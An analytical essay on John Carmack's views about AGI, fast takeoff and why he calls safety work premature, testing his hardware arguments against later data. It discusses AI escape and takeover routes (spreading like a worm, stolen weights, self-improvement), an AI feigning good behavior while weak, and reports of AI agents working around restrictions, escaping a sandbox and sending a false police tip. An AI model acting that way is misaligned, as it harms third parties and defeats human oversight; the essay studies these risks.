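# John Carmack's public skepticism about AI existential risk, fast takeoff and regulation

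## John Carmack, his company and his expectations of AI

John Carmack is an American programmer and engineer. He co-founded id Software in 1991 and was lead programmer of its games Doom and Quake. He ran the rocket company Armadillo Aerospace from 2000 to 2013, then became chief technology officer of Oculus, the virtual reality company that Facebook (now Meta) bought in 2014. Since 2022 he has run Keen Technologies, a small Dallas company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do any intellectual task a human can.

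Carmack thinks AGI is probably close, but unlike many people who share that expectation, he mostly doesn't fear the result. He considers a sudden AI takeover implausible, has called safety work premature, and opposes restrictions on the technology.

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. People who see an existential risk in AI usually worry that a very capable system will pursue something else, and that nobody will be able to stop it. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries.

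The length matters because it sets how much people can do in the meantime. During a slow takeoff, legislatures can pass laws and researchers can study the machines and repair what is wrong with them. During a fast one, people have only the precautions they took beforehand. So anyone who rules out a fast takeoff has removed one strong reason to prepare early, although a takeoff of eight months would still be very short for a legislature. (Usage has also drifted since Bostrom. Some people now call a takeoff of a year or two "fast", which makes it easy to argue past each other. Carmack's target is the version that lasts an instant.)

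### How he came to AGI

Carmack came to AI late. In *John Carmack*, an August 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled telling Fridman about four years earlier that he knew nothing about modern AI. He then rebuilt the basics himself, as he usually does with a new subject, writing neural networks from scratch in C to be sure he understood how they learn.

OpenAI's attempt to hire Carmack turned this hobby into something more serious. Sam Altman, the company's co-founder, invited him to a conference of the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Carmack went, though he normally avoids such events. He gave the fuller account of what followed in Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, an interview that Climateer Investing's *Far Beyond ChatGPT* (2023) dates to 2 February 2023. Altman had planned the meeting as a job pitch, and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were there to help.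 Carmack was flattered, since he was no expert in machine learning, and supposed that they wanted him mainly to make their systems run faster. He didn't join, but he asked Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, for a reading list. Sutskever gave him about 40 research papers and said that anyone who really learned them would know 90% of what mattered (80% in the version Carmack told Fridman). Carmack read them all several times.

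In November 2019 Carmack gave up his post at Oculus to work on AGI and stayed on as a part-time consultant, as SiliconANGLE's *John Carmack steps down as CTO of Oculus* (2019) reported. In his announcement, preserved on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, he wrote that AGI was possible and enormously valuable, and that he had a "non-negligible chance of making a difference", so by "a Pascal's Mugging sort of logic" he ought to work on it. Pascal's mugging is a philosophers' puzzle in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward seems to outweigh every ordinary consideration. Most people who invoke it mean it as a warning, but Carmack treated it as a reason to act. In 2023 he was still defending the decision in similar terms, arguing that a couple of percent chance at something worth trillions is a reasonable gamble for a man who can't be ruined by losing.

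Carmack chose AGI over cheap nuclear fission, which would have needed politics and a large team. He could pursue AGI from home, in the style of a "Victorian Gentleman Scientist", according to a longer extract of his announcement at Road to VR.

### What he expects

Carmack told Fridman that "less than six key insights" separate the field from AGI, each short enough to write on the back of an envelope. A few months later, he told Dallas Innovates that the number was half a dozen. He bases this mostly on the field's history. The ideas behind the previous decade's progress looked relatively simple to him once he understood them, and he suspects that forerunners of the missing ones are already in the literature. Some of that literature dates from the 1970s to the 1990s, when researchers dropped good ideas because their computers were too small to make them work.

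Carmack said the AI systems of 2022 only turned an input into an output, whereas a brain feeds its own activity back into itself, keeps a long-term memory and goes on learning for life. His example was Gato, a single model from the AI laboratory DeepMind that could play many Atari games. Gato had learned them from other AI players, each trained on a reward that a programmer wrote by hand for that one game. Carmack wanted a system that would spend a summer afternoon on Atari because nothing else interested it as much. He thought one of the missing insights might be a master reward, which sits above the rewards for particular tasks and produces curiosity and goals. What an AI ends up wanting is also a central problem for alignment researchers. Carmack raised it as an open engineering question and had no strong opinion about the answer.

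Carmack himself calls his count of the discoveries still to come a bet. Past discoveries look simple in hindsight, but that is weak evidence of how many remain, and he conceded to Fridman that there are probably unknown unknowns in the way.

His claim about the size of the program has more of an argument behind it. He expects the source code for AGI to run to tens of thousands of lines. The Chrome browser has 20 to 30 million, more than anyone could type in a lifetime, so on his estimate AGI is something that one person could write. The argument goes by way of the genome:

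1. Human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information. (This is right. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters of four kinds, so two bits each, which comes to some 775 megabytes.)
2. Only a small part of that, which Carmack puts at about 40 megabytes, specifies the brain, and evolution did not pack it tightly.
3. Human intelligence therefore grows out of a short set of instructions, and a program for AGI can be short too.

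He adds that the AI systems of the day already fit the pattern. The core code of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, or of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, takes thousands of lines on top of a large shared framework. Most of each system consists of what it learns. Carmack estimated that the brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, about 500 times the number of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. He thinks this overstates the gap, because brains are slow and sloppy and spend much of their capacity on things that don't matter for the comparison.

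The genome argument makes it hard to insist that general intelligence needs an enormous hand-written program. But at 30 or 40 characters per line, 40 megabytes is roughly a million lines, well above Carmack's figure. Getting down to tens of thousands depends on the genome's loose packing and on the precedent of GPT-3 and similar models. The genome also needs a cell to read it, a body to grow in, and years of experience, though Carmack allows for the experience and plans to feed his system a lifetime of it. The argument limits how long the program needs to be but doesn't establish when anyone will find it, and even a short program can be very hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find this one.

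Carmack's practical test for AGI is a "universal remote worker" that can do anything a person does through a computer. A customer would go to a website and order "five Franks today and 10 Amys", and they would turn up in the video meeting. He told Fridman that such workers will need thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and might cost $1,000 an hour at first, so only businesses with important decisions to make would hire them. This expensive hardware is also central to his case against a fast takeoff. He expects the cost to fall a thousandfold over a couple of decades, to a dollar an hour, so that everybody can have an entourage. He told Dallas Innovates that a world of eight billion people is far better than one of 50 million, and he thinks artificial beings will add to it in the same way.

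Carmack has given odds for "signs of life", his phrase for the first system that most people would recognize as a learning being, well before it matters economically, but not for the remote workers. Around 2019 or 2020 he put the chance of seeing signs of life by 2030 at 50%. In August 2022 he told Fridman that he might have moved to 55 or 60%, because progress seemed to be speeding up a little. In the Dallas Innovates interview he gave about 60% for 2030 and 95% for 2050. Thubron's *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030* reports a later estimate, without a percentage, from September 2023, when he said that "something really big and important" was six to eight years from being publicly visible, which means 2029 to 2031.

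It's not obvious how to score this forecast. Carmack told Fridman that signs of life would look like a toddler with a learning disability, able to enjoy a favorite show and to learn in a recognizably human way. He thought many engineers and child-development specialists could develop it from there, since they could restore it to an earlier state and try each lesson again. He first described a being roughly on a human level to Dallas Innovates, but later in the same interview he again described a toddler, one who can't multiply.

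The vagueness became important in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. Brockman said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition. It also reports Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. That is much closer to what Carmack was asking for than anything available in 2022, but Astra still isn't the lifelong learner he described. Models like this may well pass much of his remote-worker test before any system passes his toddler test, which is the reverse of the order he expected. He did also predict, though, that narrower AI would create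 trillions of dollars of value along the way. We can't tell from his 2022 and 2023 interviews how he would score Astra.

### Keen Technologies

By the summer of 2022, Carmack had noticed that he was drifting. He kept checking in on his old colleagues at Meta, and he could easily afford to spend a million dollars a year on experiments for the rest of his life. He took outside investment because he thought he would work harder if he risked wasting other people's money. His company, Keen, raised $20 million that August. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross led the round, according to Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup* (2022), and the backers included Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe and the venture firm Sequoia Capital. In December, Carmack resigned from Meta altogether to work on AGI full time.

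Carmack told Dallas Innovates that it would be "incredibly hubristic" to claim he would reach artificial general intelligence before OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories. He offered Keen's investors a fair chance that he would personally work out some of the important missing pieces. The big laboratories hire from the same pool and copy each other within months, so he thinks somebody should search elsewhere. He also planned to spend slowly and find his six insights before filling a warehouse with GPUs.

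On 25 September 2023 Keen announced a partnership with Richard Sutton, a principal founder of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error from rewards. *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), the announcement from Amii, the Alberta institute where Sutton is chief scientific advisor, set the goal of a "genuine AI prototype by 2030", including signs of life. Sutton called it audacious for such a small team to compete with companies spending billions. Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* (2023) reported that Carmack, at the same event, called himself an unashamed capitalist and said the work could make him a trillionaire. He therefore has a large financial stake in how governments treat AGI.

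The company stayed tiny. In *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*, the blogger Lex put the team at six people around the time Carmack gave a conference talk on Keen's research. In July 2026 its best-known scientist, Sutton, left with his collaborator Khurram Javed to start Oak Lab, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Sutton praised Carmack as he left and said he wanted to follow a slightly different path.

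### Where his views are on record

Carmack has said little publicly about AI risk. The Fridman interview is the one long source. The others are a few shorter interviews, remarks at events, posts on X and the 2025 conference talk, which Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes as being about a robot that plays a real Atari console. Most of the detailed material dates from 2022 and early 2023, before the models that people now argue about existed, and he may have changed his mind on any of it since.

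Quotations from the Lex Fridman Podcast interview also need some care, because the two available transcripts are machine-made, and one renders OpenAI as "opening eye". They agree on Carmack's odds, the number of missing insights and the size of the code, but only one labels the speakers. That transcript attributes to Fridman the line that AGI would "change the course of human history", which Dallas Innovates credited to Carmack in its funding story. Carmack said something nearly as grand later in the conversation, so the error doesn't seriously misrepresent him. His main explanation of why he doesn't expect a fast takeoff takes up about four minutes of the five-hour interview.

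## Why Carmack rejects a fast takeoff

Carmack's target is an old story: an AI becomes very capable, escapes onto the internet and seizes other computers before anyone can react. On the Lex Fridman Podcast he called this "clearly nonsense". Fridman asked whether he had some deep intuition about it or whether his doubt came from the physical world, and Carmack gave an engineer's answer, almost all of it about hardware. It comes apart into five claims:

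1. The first AGI will need thousands of GPUs.
2. Data centers take years to build, so nobody, including an AI, can suddenly have many more GPUs.
3. Even an AI with perfect hacking ability would spread slowly, because "you just can't open TCP connections above a certain rate". (TCP is the protocol behind most internet traffic. Two computers must exchange a few short messages before either can send the other any data.)
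4. The AI's software will suit one particular chip and one particular interconnect, meaning the links that carry data between chips working on the same computation. It won't simply run somewhere else.
5. An AI spread over phones and other household devices would think too slowly to be dangerous.

Scarce hardware would slow an AI wherever it was, but the limit on connections, the dependence on particular chips and the slowness of phones matter only if the AI tries to leave its data center. An AI might also become far more capable by improving its own software where it already runs. Carmack didn't address that possibility in his answer to Fridman.

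### Chips and data centers

Carmack pointed out that in 2022 a customer couldn't easily rent even a thousand GPUs from a cloud company. He had also heard of builders who wired a data center's network wrongly and needed a month to redo it.

The supply has since changed a great deal. By January 2026 the world had computing capacity equal to more than 15 million H100s, an Nvidia processor that serves as the unit of measure, according to an estimate from the research group Epoch AI in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Suppose an AGI needs 5,000 of them. The world could then have run 3,000 such systems at once. Carmack also guessed that one set of GPUs might run a "clan of 128" minds side by side, which brings the total to 384,000 human-level workers. This is rough, and nobody would hand over every chip on Earth. Still, Carmack could be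 right that AGI needs thousands of GPUs, and the requirement would hold back the first AGI much less than he supposed, because the GPUs already exist. (For the much weaker AI agents of today, meaning systems that carry out tasks in many steps, Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion that could soon exist, if they all run on cheap models.)

His claim that data centers take years to build is accurate for a new site, counting from the first plans, but less accurate for growth in the largest AI data centers. According to Epoch AI, the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The Colossus 1 data center grew from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025.

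Chip sales have grown at a similar pace. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from Epoch AI's estimate of roughly sixfold in 2023. Capacity to run agents has grown faster than raw computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li compares its 4.6-fold growth with 2.6-fold growth in computation.

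None of this supports the idea of a sudden AI takeover, which is supposed to take days rather than seven months. The chips are also already in use. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than supply. An AI that needed much more computing power would have to take it from paying customers, and they would probably notice the loss.

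### Escaping over the network

The limit on connections is the weakest of the five claims, because a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, can search from every computer it infects. The older internet addressing system has about 4.3 billion addresses. Carmack would be right if only one computer were searching, since it would need 50 days to try them all at 1,000 a second. At the same rate per computer, 10,000 infected computers need about seven minutes.

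Real worms have spread quickly across networks despite limits on what each machine can do. In 2001 Code Red infected some 350,000 computers in less than a day. In 2003 Slammer reached most of the computers vulnerable to it in about ten minutes. It didn't open TCP connections, because the whole worm fit into one small packet of data that needed no preliminary exchange.

Slammer, however, was only about 400 bytes long, while the parameters of a large AI model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more. Sending a terabyte takes over two hours at one gigabit per second, and the receiving machine needs the chips to run the model. So Carmack has a stronger case if he means that an AI can't copy its whole self across the internet in minutes. But an AI could stay in its data center and send out a small program that carries out its commands, as criminals have done for decades with networks of hijacked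 computers. Perhaps a better objection to the story is that controlling a lot of computers is far from controlling the world, though Carmack didn't make that objection.

Carmack granted his imaginary AI perfect hacking ability for the sake of argument, and real systems have since become much better at hacking. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked on its own from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users.

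The claim that an AGI will fit only its own chips has some support, since AI developers put real work into matching their software to the hardware, and moving it takes more work. But Anthropic uses both Colossus 1, which has Nvidia chips, and an Amazon site with Amazon's own chips. Soon after the interview, a commenter on the forum LessWrong made a more basic objection, that an AGI needn't copy itself to unfamiliar hardware because it might write or train a different system that suits that hardware. The commenter allowed that the first AGI probably couldn't do this if progress is smooth, although it might wait until it could. The objection is a good reply to the claim about chips, but a weaker one to the argument about the shortage of hardware, because training a capable successor also takes a lot of computing power.

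Carmack did think an AGI could leave its data center if someone stole it. He told Fridman that all of its code would fit on a thumb drive. He thought the thief would still need to build the right data center and give the system its life experience. Building the data center would be a real obstacle, but the thief could skip the life experience by also stealing a saved copy of what the AI had learned. Carmack's plan to let trainers rewind an AI and repeat a lesson requires such a copy.

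### A million phones

Fridman pushed back by imagining an AI moving through computing power spread across billions of phones and even refrigerators. Carmack replied that raw computation is usually the easy part. A computer also needs memory and a way to move data around, and supercomputer designers have had to balance the three since the earliest machines. GPUs in a warehouse pass their intermediate results to one another over very fast dedicated links, while phones have a much slower 5G connection.

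Carmack guessed that an AGI divided among a million phones, instead of a thousand GPUs in one place, might run at a thousandth of the speed. A minute of thought would then take nearly 17 hours. An eight-hour working day would take 11 months, during which people could unplug many of the phones.

The arithmetic is sound for one large mind cut into a million pieces, but it doesn't apply to a million small minds. A phone can hold a complete, much weaker model that runs at normal speed, and such models could cooperate by sending each other text, which a 5G connection carries easily. How dangerous that would be depends on how capable a model cheap hardware can run, and Carmack's own forecast on that was cautious.

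### How fast AI gets cheaper

Carmack forecast that the cost of AGI would fall a thousandfold over "the next couple decades". Over 20 years, that would mean cost-efficiency improving by about 41% a year. He called the thousandfold fall easy, so he may have meant it as a minimum.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, measured something close to this. It found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for instance, an OpenAI reasoning model cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

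At 13-fold a year, Carmack's thousandfold improvement would take two years and eight months. The decline slows as a given level of performance gets older, from 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even at a constant 4.7-fold a year, the improvement would take only four and a half years.

Roodman and Bye found that this price has fallen six times as fast as the price of computing. As compound rates, that means computing gets about 53% more cost-effective each year, which isn't far from Carmack's 41%, so his forecast looks reasonable for hardware. Most of the fall in price, and hence the gap, must have come from other sources, probably better models and competition, which soon removes the premium a company can charge for a new ability.

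Some evidence also supports Carmack. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) gathered about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. By this measure, prices roughly halved each year, so a thousandfold fall would take nine and a half years. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more tokens per task, which offset the lower price per token. Zhu's index depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, though, and changes by a large part of its value when he leaves out those whose questions may have leaked into training data. For someone hiring Carmack's remote workers, the price of finished work matters more than the price of reaching a given benchmark score. If the price of AGI follows the price of completed tasks in Zhu's data, AGI could stay expensive for a long time.

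### The smooth spectrum

Carmack also expects AI to arrive gradually because he thinks animal intelligence is closer to human intelligence than most people like to believe. In his view, brains developed along a "smooth spectrum", and culture and speech make the gap look bigger than it is. He said he had tried to get Elon Musk to wire a human voice box to a pig at Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, and let the pig start learning words. He expects AI to follow the same path in full view of everyone, first behaving recognizably like an animal and then like a slow toddler.

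Even if Carmack is right that human brains differ only modestly from chimpanzee brains, humans have far more power than chimpanzees. A smooth rise in ability can still produce a sudden change in what that ability can accomplish. If culture accounts for most of the gap between the two species, that also weakens his argument. Humans needed thousands of years to accumulate their culture, and each child needs years to absorb a little of it, whereas an AI can train on most of the written record in a few months.

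The LessWrong commenter noticed another tension, between Carmack's belief that only a handful of insights are missing and his expectation of smooth progress. The last insight could turn a system that doesn't work into one that does. Carmack could answer that new ideas usually start out weak. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, dates from 2017, and getting from there to ChatGPT took five years of refinement and larger computers. But part of that time was spent building the computers. Millions of GPUs are already running today, so a new insight could go from a weak first version to a strong one much faster.

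### Better software on the same chips

Many people who now worry about a fast takeoff don't imagine an AI escaping at all. They imagine AI systems doing AI research inside a company that is happy to let them. The usual model is a feedback loop. Suppose that AIs do all of the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers. On the other hand, researchers find the easy ideas first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the previous one. The outcome depends on how much more. If the first doubling takes six months:

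| Work for each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 19 months |
| 2 times | the same | 5 years |
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 57 years |

So a fairly small disagreement about how quickly ideas get harder to find becomes an enormous disagreement about the future.

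A stronger version of Carmack's argument about limited hardware applies here. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests run on the same chips. If twice as many researchers produce only 1.4 times as much research because they are all waiting for a turn, the 19 months in the table become five years. People who expect a fast takeoff reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing each test needs. Skeptics answer that a trick that works in a small model often fails in a large one, so the tests that count keep getting bigger. The model can't settle this without a measurement of how well extra researchers can substitute for extra chips.

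Software gains may also run out. The forum post *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* makes this case with Carmack himself as the example. It argues that programmers like him quickly got almost everything they could out of each new generation of hardware, and that nobody, however clever, will ever run a modern game engine on an old Atari. That seems right about the Atari, but AI doesn't look close to such a limit. In Roodman and Bye's science example, the price fell 725-fold in under 18 months, and hardware improving at its usual rate would explain only about a twofold fall.

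The most striking evidence that the loop may already be running comes from pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text. The loss measures the model's errors on text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation group METR, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

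A faster fall in the loss doesn't prove that AI caused the speedup. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, offers a more mundane explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once and used the larger computers that had become available in the meantime. The timing fits, since Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. But a backlog of research eventually runs out, so gw's explanation will be much harder to believe if the loss is still falling this fast at the end of 2027.

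The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, similarly doubts that AI coding agents explain Anthropic's faster progress. In late 2025, Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and many people credited the agents. But OpenAI's models had sped up by the same factor in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and agents were still too weak to be the cause. If agents had then doubled the pace again, the frontier would be advancing four times as fast as it did before reasoning models, and nostalgebraist doesn't see that. Perhaps Anthropic got its gains from reasoning later than OpenAI did. However, Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's latest model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored above the earlier trend for reasoning models, although one model is limited evidence.

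Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret that evidence. Loss is also an incomplete measure. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, takes the feedback loop seriously enough to write that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

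### An instant or a year

Carmack never told Fridman how long a takeoff would have to last for him to find it believable. He ruled out taking over the world "in an instant", and the LessWrong commenter observed that Carmack clearly finds two weeks implausible too, but that his view of two years is unclear. His case against an instant takeover is good. Moving a large AI takes time and suitable chips, getting more chips takes months, and even the most explosive scenario in the table above takes a year and a half.

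The same facts offer much less protection against a takeoff that lasts two years. At recent rates, the largest data center would grow about elevenfold in that time and the world's capacity to run agents about twentyfold, even if neither people nor AI improved the software.

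## Why Carmack calls safety work premature, and what this means for Keen

Carmack's belief in a slow takeoff matters most because he uses it to put off work on safety. The subject came up indirectly on the Lex Fridman Podcast, after Fridman said that if people want AI systems to be beings, they have to let them walk away from anyone who treats them badly. Carmack agreed that it's disturbing to see people be mean to robots, but thought there might be more danger in people becoming too emotionally invested in early AI systems. Fridman added that an AI could manipulate such people. Carmack didn't address that, but said he stays away from discussions of AI ethics and feels much the same about safety, which he called "just premature".

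His argument took about a minute:

1. Takeoff won't be fast.
2. People will therefore have time to debate safety once they know the shape of what they are debating.
3. Until then the debate is impractical.
4. So he wouldn't put any of his money into safety work yet.

He put the opposite view down partly to temperament, to "a certain class of people that enjoy thinking about impractical things". But he also stated their case fairly, saying that societies are slow to reach a consensus and even to come up with ideas, so anyone who expects AI to move quickly has a reason to start early. "Maybe that's true," he said. His position in August 2022 was a judgment about what was worth funding. He didn't claim that AGI would be safe or that other people should stop working on the problem.

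Carmack has a point about not knowing what form AGI will take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that took up the alignment problem long before most people had heard of it, spent years on the mathematics of idealized reasoners, and little of that work has found a use in language models. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that in April 2022 the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, announced a new strategy of "death with dignity" because, in his view, humanity obviously wasn't going to solve alignment.

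Other early work proved useful, though. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, published a way to train an AI from human judgments. A person watches two short clips of the AI's behavior and picks the better one. The system learns to predict those choices and uses its predictions as a reward. The researchers tested this on Atari games and on a simulated robot, which learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices. Five years later OpenAI used a version of the method to make ChatGPT. The 2017 work was done before anyone had an AI comparable to a toddler or knew what the first widely useful AI would look like.

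### A toddler as the signal to start

Carmack told Fridman that the time to start discussing safety and ethics in earnest will come once somebody has built the AI he forecasts, one comparable to a slow but teachable toddler, and probably no sooner.

It makes sense to want to study a toddler-level AI, because few dangerous technologies can be studied in such a weak and repeatable form. The AI would be too weak to do much harm, and researchers could restore it to earlier states to find out how its wants form and which kinds of teaching go wrong.

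The problem with waiting until then is that Carmack also expects engineers and teachers to pour in to develop the toddler, and from there he thinks AGI is "a done deal". The conversation about safety would begin just as everyone else started working to finish AGI. The argument for waiting needs an estimate of how long that work would take, and he never gave one. In his interview with Dallas Innovates in early 2023, he gave 60% odds of signs of life in 2030 and separately imagined a world with remote AI workers "10 years from now". That would leave about three years between them, but he was supposing rather than forecasting, so the figure is weak evidence.

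The models of 2026 probably don't meet Carmack's own standard for when safety work should begin. He wanted to see a being that learns throughout its life, and in May 2025 he still didn't see one in language models. They "can know everything without learning anything", he said in a talk that Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for AI developers, wrote up on its blog.

The complaint has since become less accurate. An AI agent now feeds its own output back into itself for hours, keeps notes, and can work out an unfamiliar game while playing it, as OpenAI's Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. But unlike a child's brain, the model's parameters normally stay fixed while the agent works, so anything it figures out and doesn't write down is lost when the session ends.

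However, GLM 5.3 can break into a web browser, which no toddler can do. Carmack's signal tracks how much an AI resembles a child, but the danger depends on what the AI can do and what it is trying to do. He came close to this point when he told Fridman to expect a "doom version" of AGI, a reference to his game Doom, which looked three-dimensional but drew its levels from a flat floor plan. Such an AI would be "all smoke and mirrors" but still enormously useful. He didn't discuss whether it might also be enormously harmful. If AI of this kind keeps improving, people could face most of the problems he wanted to postpone before anyone builds a toddler-like AI.

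### Speed and goals

The best-known case for expecting disaster comes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book has the thesis in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* gives their claim in a sentence: the big AI companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and if they succeed, life on Earth will end. The reasoning behind claims like this usually runs as follows:

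1. Companies will build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. Training doesn't let them choose exactly what such a system pursues, so it may well pursue something they didn't intend.
3. Whatever it pursues, it will get more of it by acquiring resources and by preventing people from switching it off.
4. By the time people see the problem, they will be too slow or too weak to correct it.

Carmack agrees that AGI is coming, and called it "essentially inevitable" in the Dallas Innovates interview. His points about GPUs and networks concern whether people will have time to respond. He has said little about the possibility that a capable system will pursue the wrong goals. This is a gap in his case, because extra time only helps people who can tell that something is wrong. An AI that understood its situation might behave well for years because it was still too weak to do otherwise, and to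 observers this would look like success.

The closest he came to the subject was saying that "we will be in control of the reward signals". He was answering a question about whether an AI needs a fear of death, so it would be unfair to treat the remark as his theory of alignment. The remark is true, but controlling the reward doesn't mean controlling what the system learns from it. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this with CoinRun, a simple platform game. They trained an AI on levels in which the coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the AI often ran straight past it to the end of the level. The researchers had complete control of the reward, and it was correct throughout training, but the AI had learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

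Carmack treats people who fear AI as sincere. He told Fridman that Elon Musk, as far as he could tell, was completely serious about AGI as an existential threat. He had tried to draw Musk out on the subject, but Musk didn't want to discuss it, and Carmack sensed some fatalism. He found this odd because Musk's car company, Tesla, might end up leading the way to AGI. He didn't say whether he thought Musk had good reasons for his fear.

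He doesn't appear to have answered the extinction argument on X since then. In an April 2025 post, which Willison preserves, Carmack addressed the worry that AI will take people's jobs. He compared AI to power tools and wrote that telling people not to use them for that reason is "not a winning strategy". The post doesn't show what he now thinks about extinction.

### Can the work wait?

The LessWrong commenter who criticized Carmack's view of takeoff also thought Carmack was too confident that people could solve the safety problem once they could see it. The commenter guessed that Carmack had in mind something like the engineering problems people have solved before. But the machines people have made safe so far were all narrow. They didn't try to hide their faults from inspectors, and neither did Carmack's rockets. Nobody had to make such a machine pursue exactly what its makers intended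 and then rely on it in situations they hadn't anticipated.

In Carmack's defense, language models are now fairly general, and developers have got them to do roughly what users want by ordinary trial and error. They release a model, find out where it fails, and train it again. This has worked better than many people expected, but on systems whose mistakes people can usually spot and survive. I don't know of any good reason to be sure it will keep working once people can neither spot the mistakes nor survive them.

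Waiting may also leave too little time. The method behind ChatGPT took five years to go from Atari games to a product, and the European Union took more than three to turn its proposed AI Act into law. If AI takes three years to go from toddler to remote worker, an effort that starts from nothing at the toddler stage could easily finish late. Carmack could reply that research would go much faster with a real system to study, especially one that researchers can rewind, and that a dollar spent then would do more than ten spent now on guesses. Another LessWrong commenter made a related point in his favor, arguing that if Carmack succeeded in raising a childlike AGI in virtual reality, safety researchers would have to throw out most of their existing work.

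This is a decent argument for spending most of the money later, but not for spending nothing now, because someone has to train the researchers and work out which experiments to run on a toddler-level AI. If that AI can't plan a deception, researchers also won't learn much from it about an adult-level AI that can.

Carmack's refusal to pay for safety work is also in tension with the Pascal's mugging logic that led him to AGI. If he saw a 2% chance that he was wrong about takeoff, by the same logic he should spend something on the downside. One percent of Keen's first $20 million is $200,000, less than the quarter of a million he told Fridman he had paid for a computer, partly to motivate himself to use it. He could fairly answer that he knows how to write AI software but not how to make a safety project succeed, and that high stakes don't make a useless project useful. But his case would then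 depend on early safety work being useless, which the speed of takeoff can't establish.

The objection that has gained most since 2022 is that some of the problems are already here. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had described public alarm over OpenAI agents that escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and hacked the website of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

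Anthropic called the impact of its incidents minimal, and the police tip ended up as spam. A defender of Carmack could say that gradualism is working as he predicted, because the failures arrive early and small, people notice them, and engineers respond. Anthropic, for example, cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. I find that persuasive as a reason not to panic. It also means that safety work has already started, because a company needs people looking for such failures in order to respond to them. Even so, Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the police tip. "I don't think it's a problem yet" was defensible in 2022 but would be much harder to defend now.

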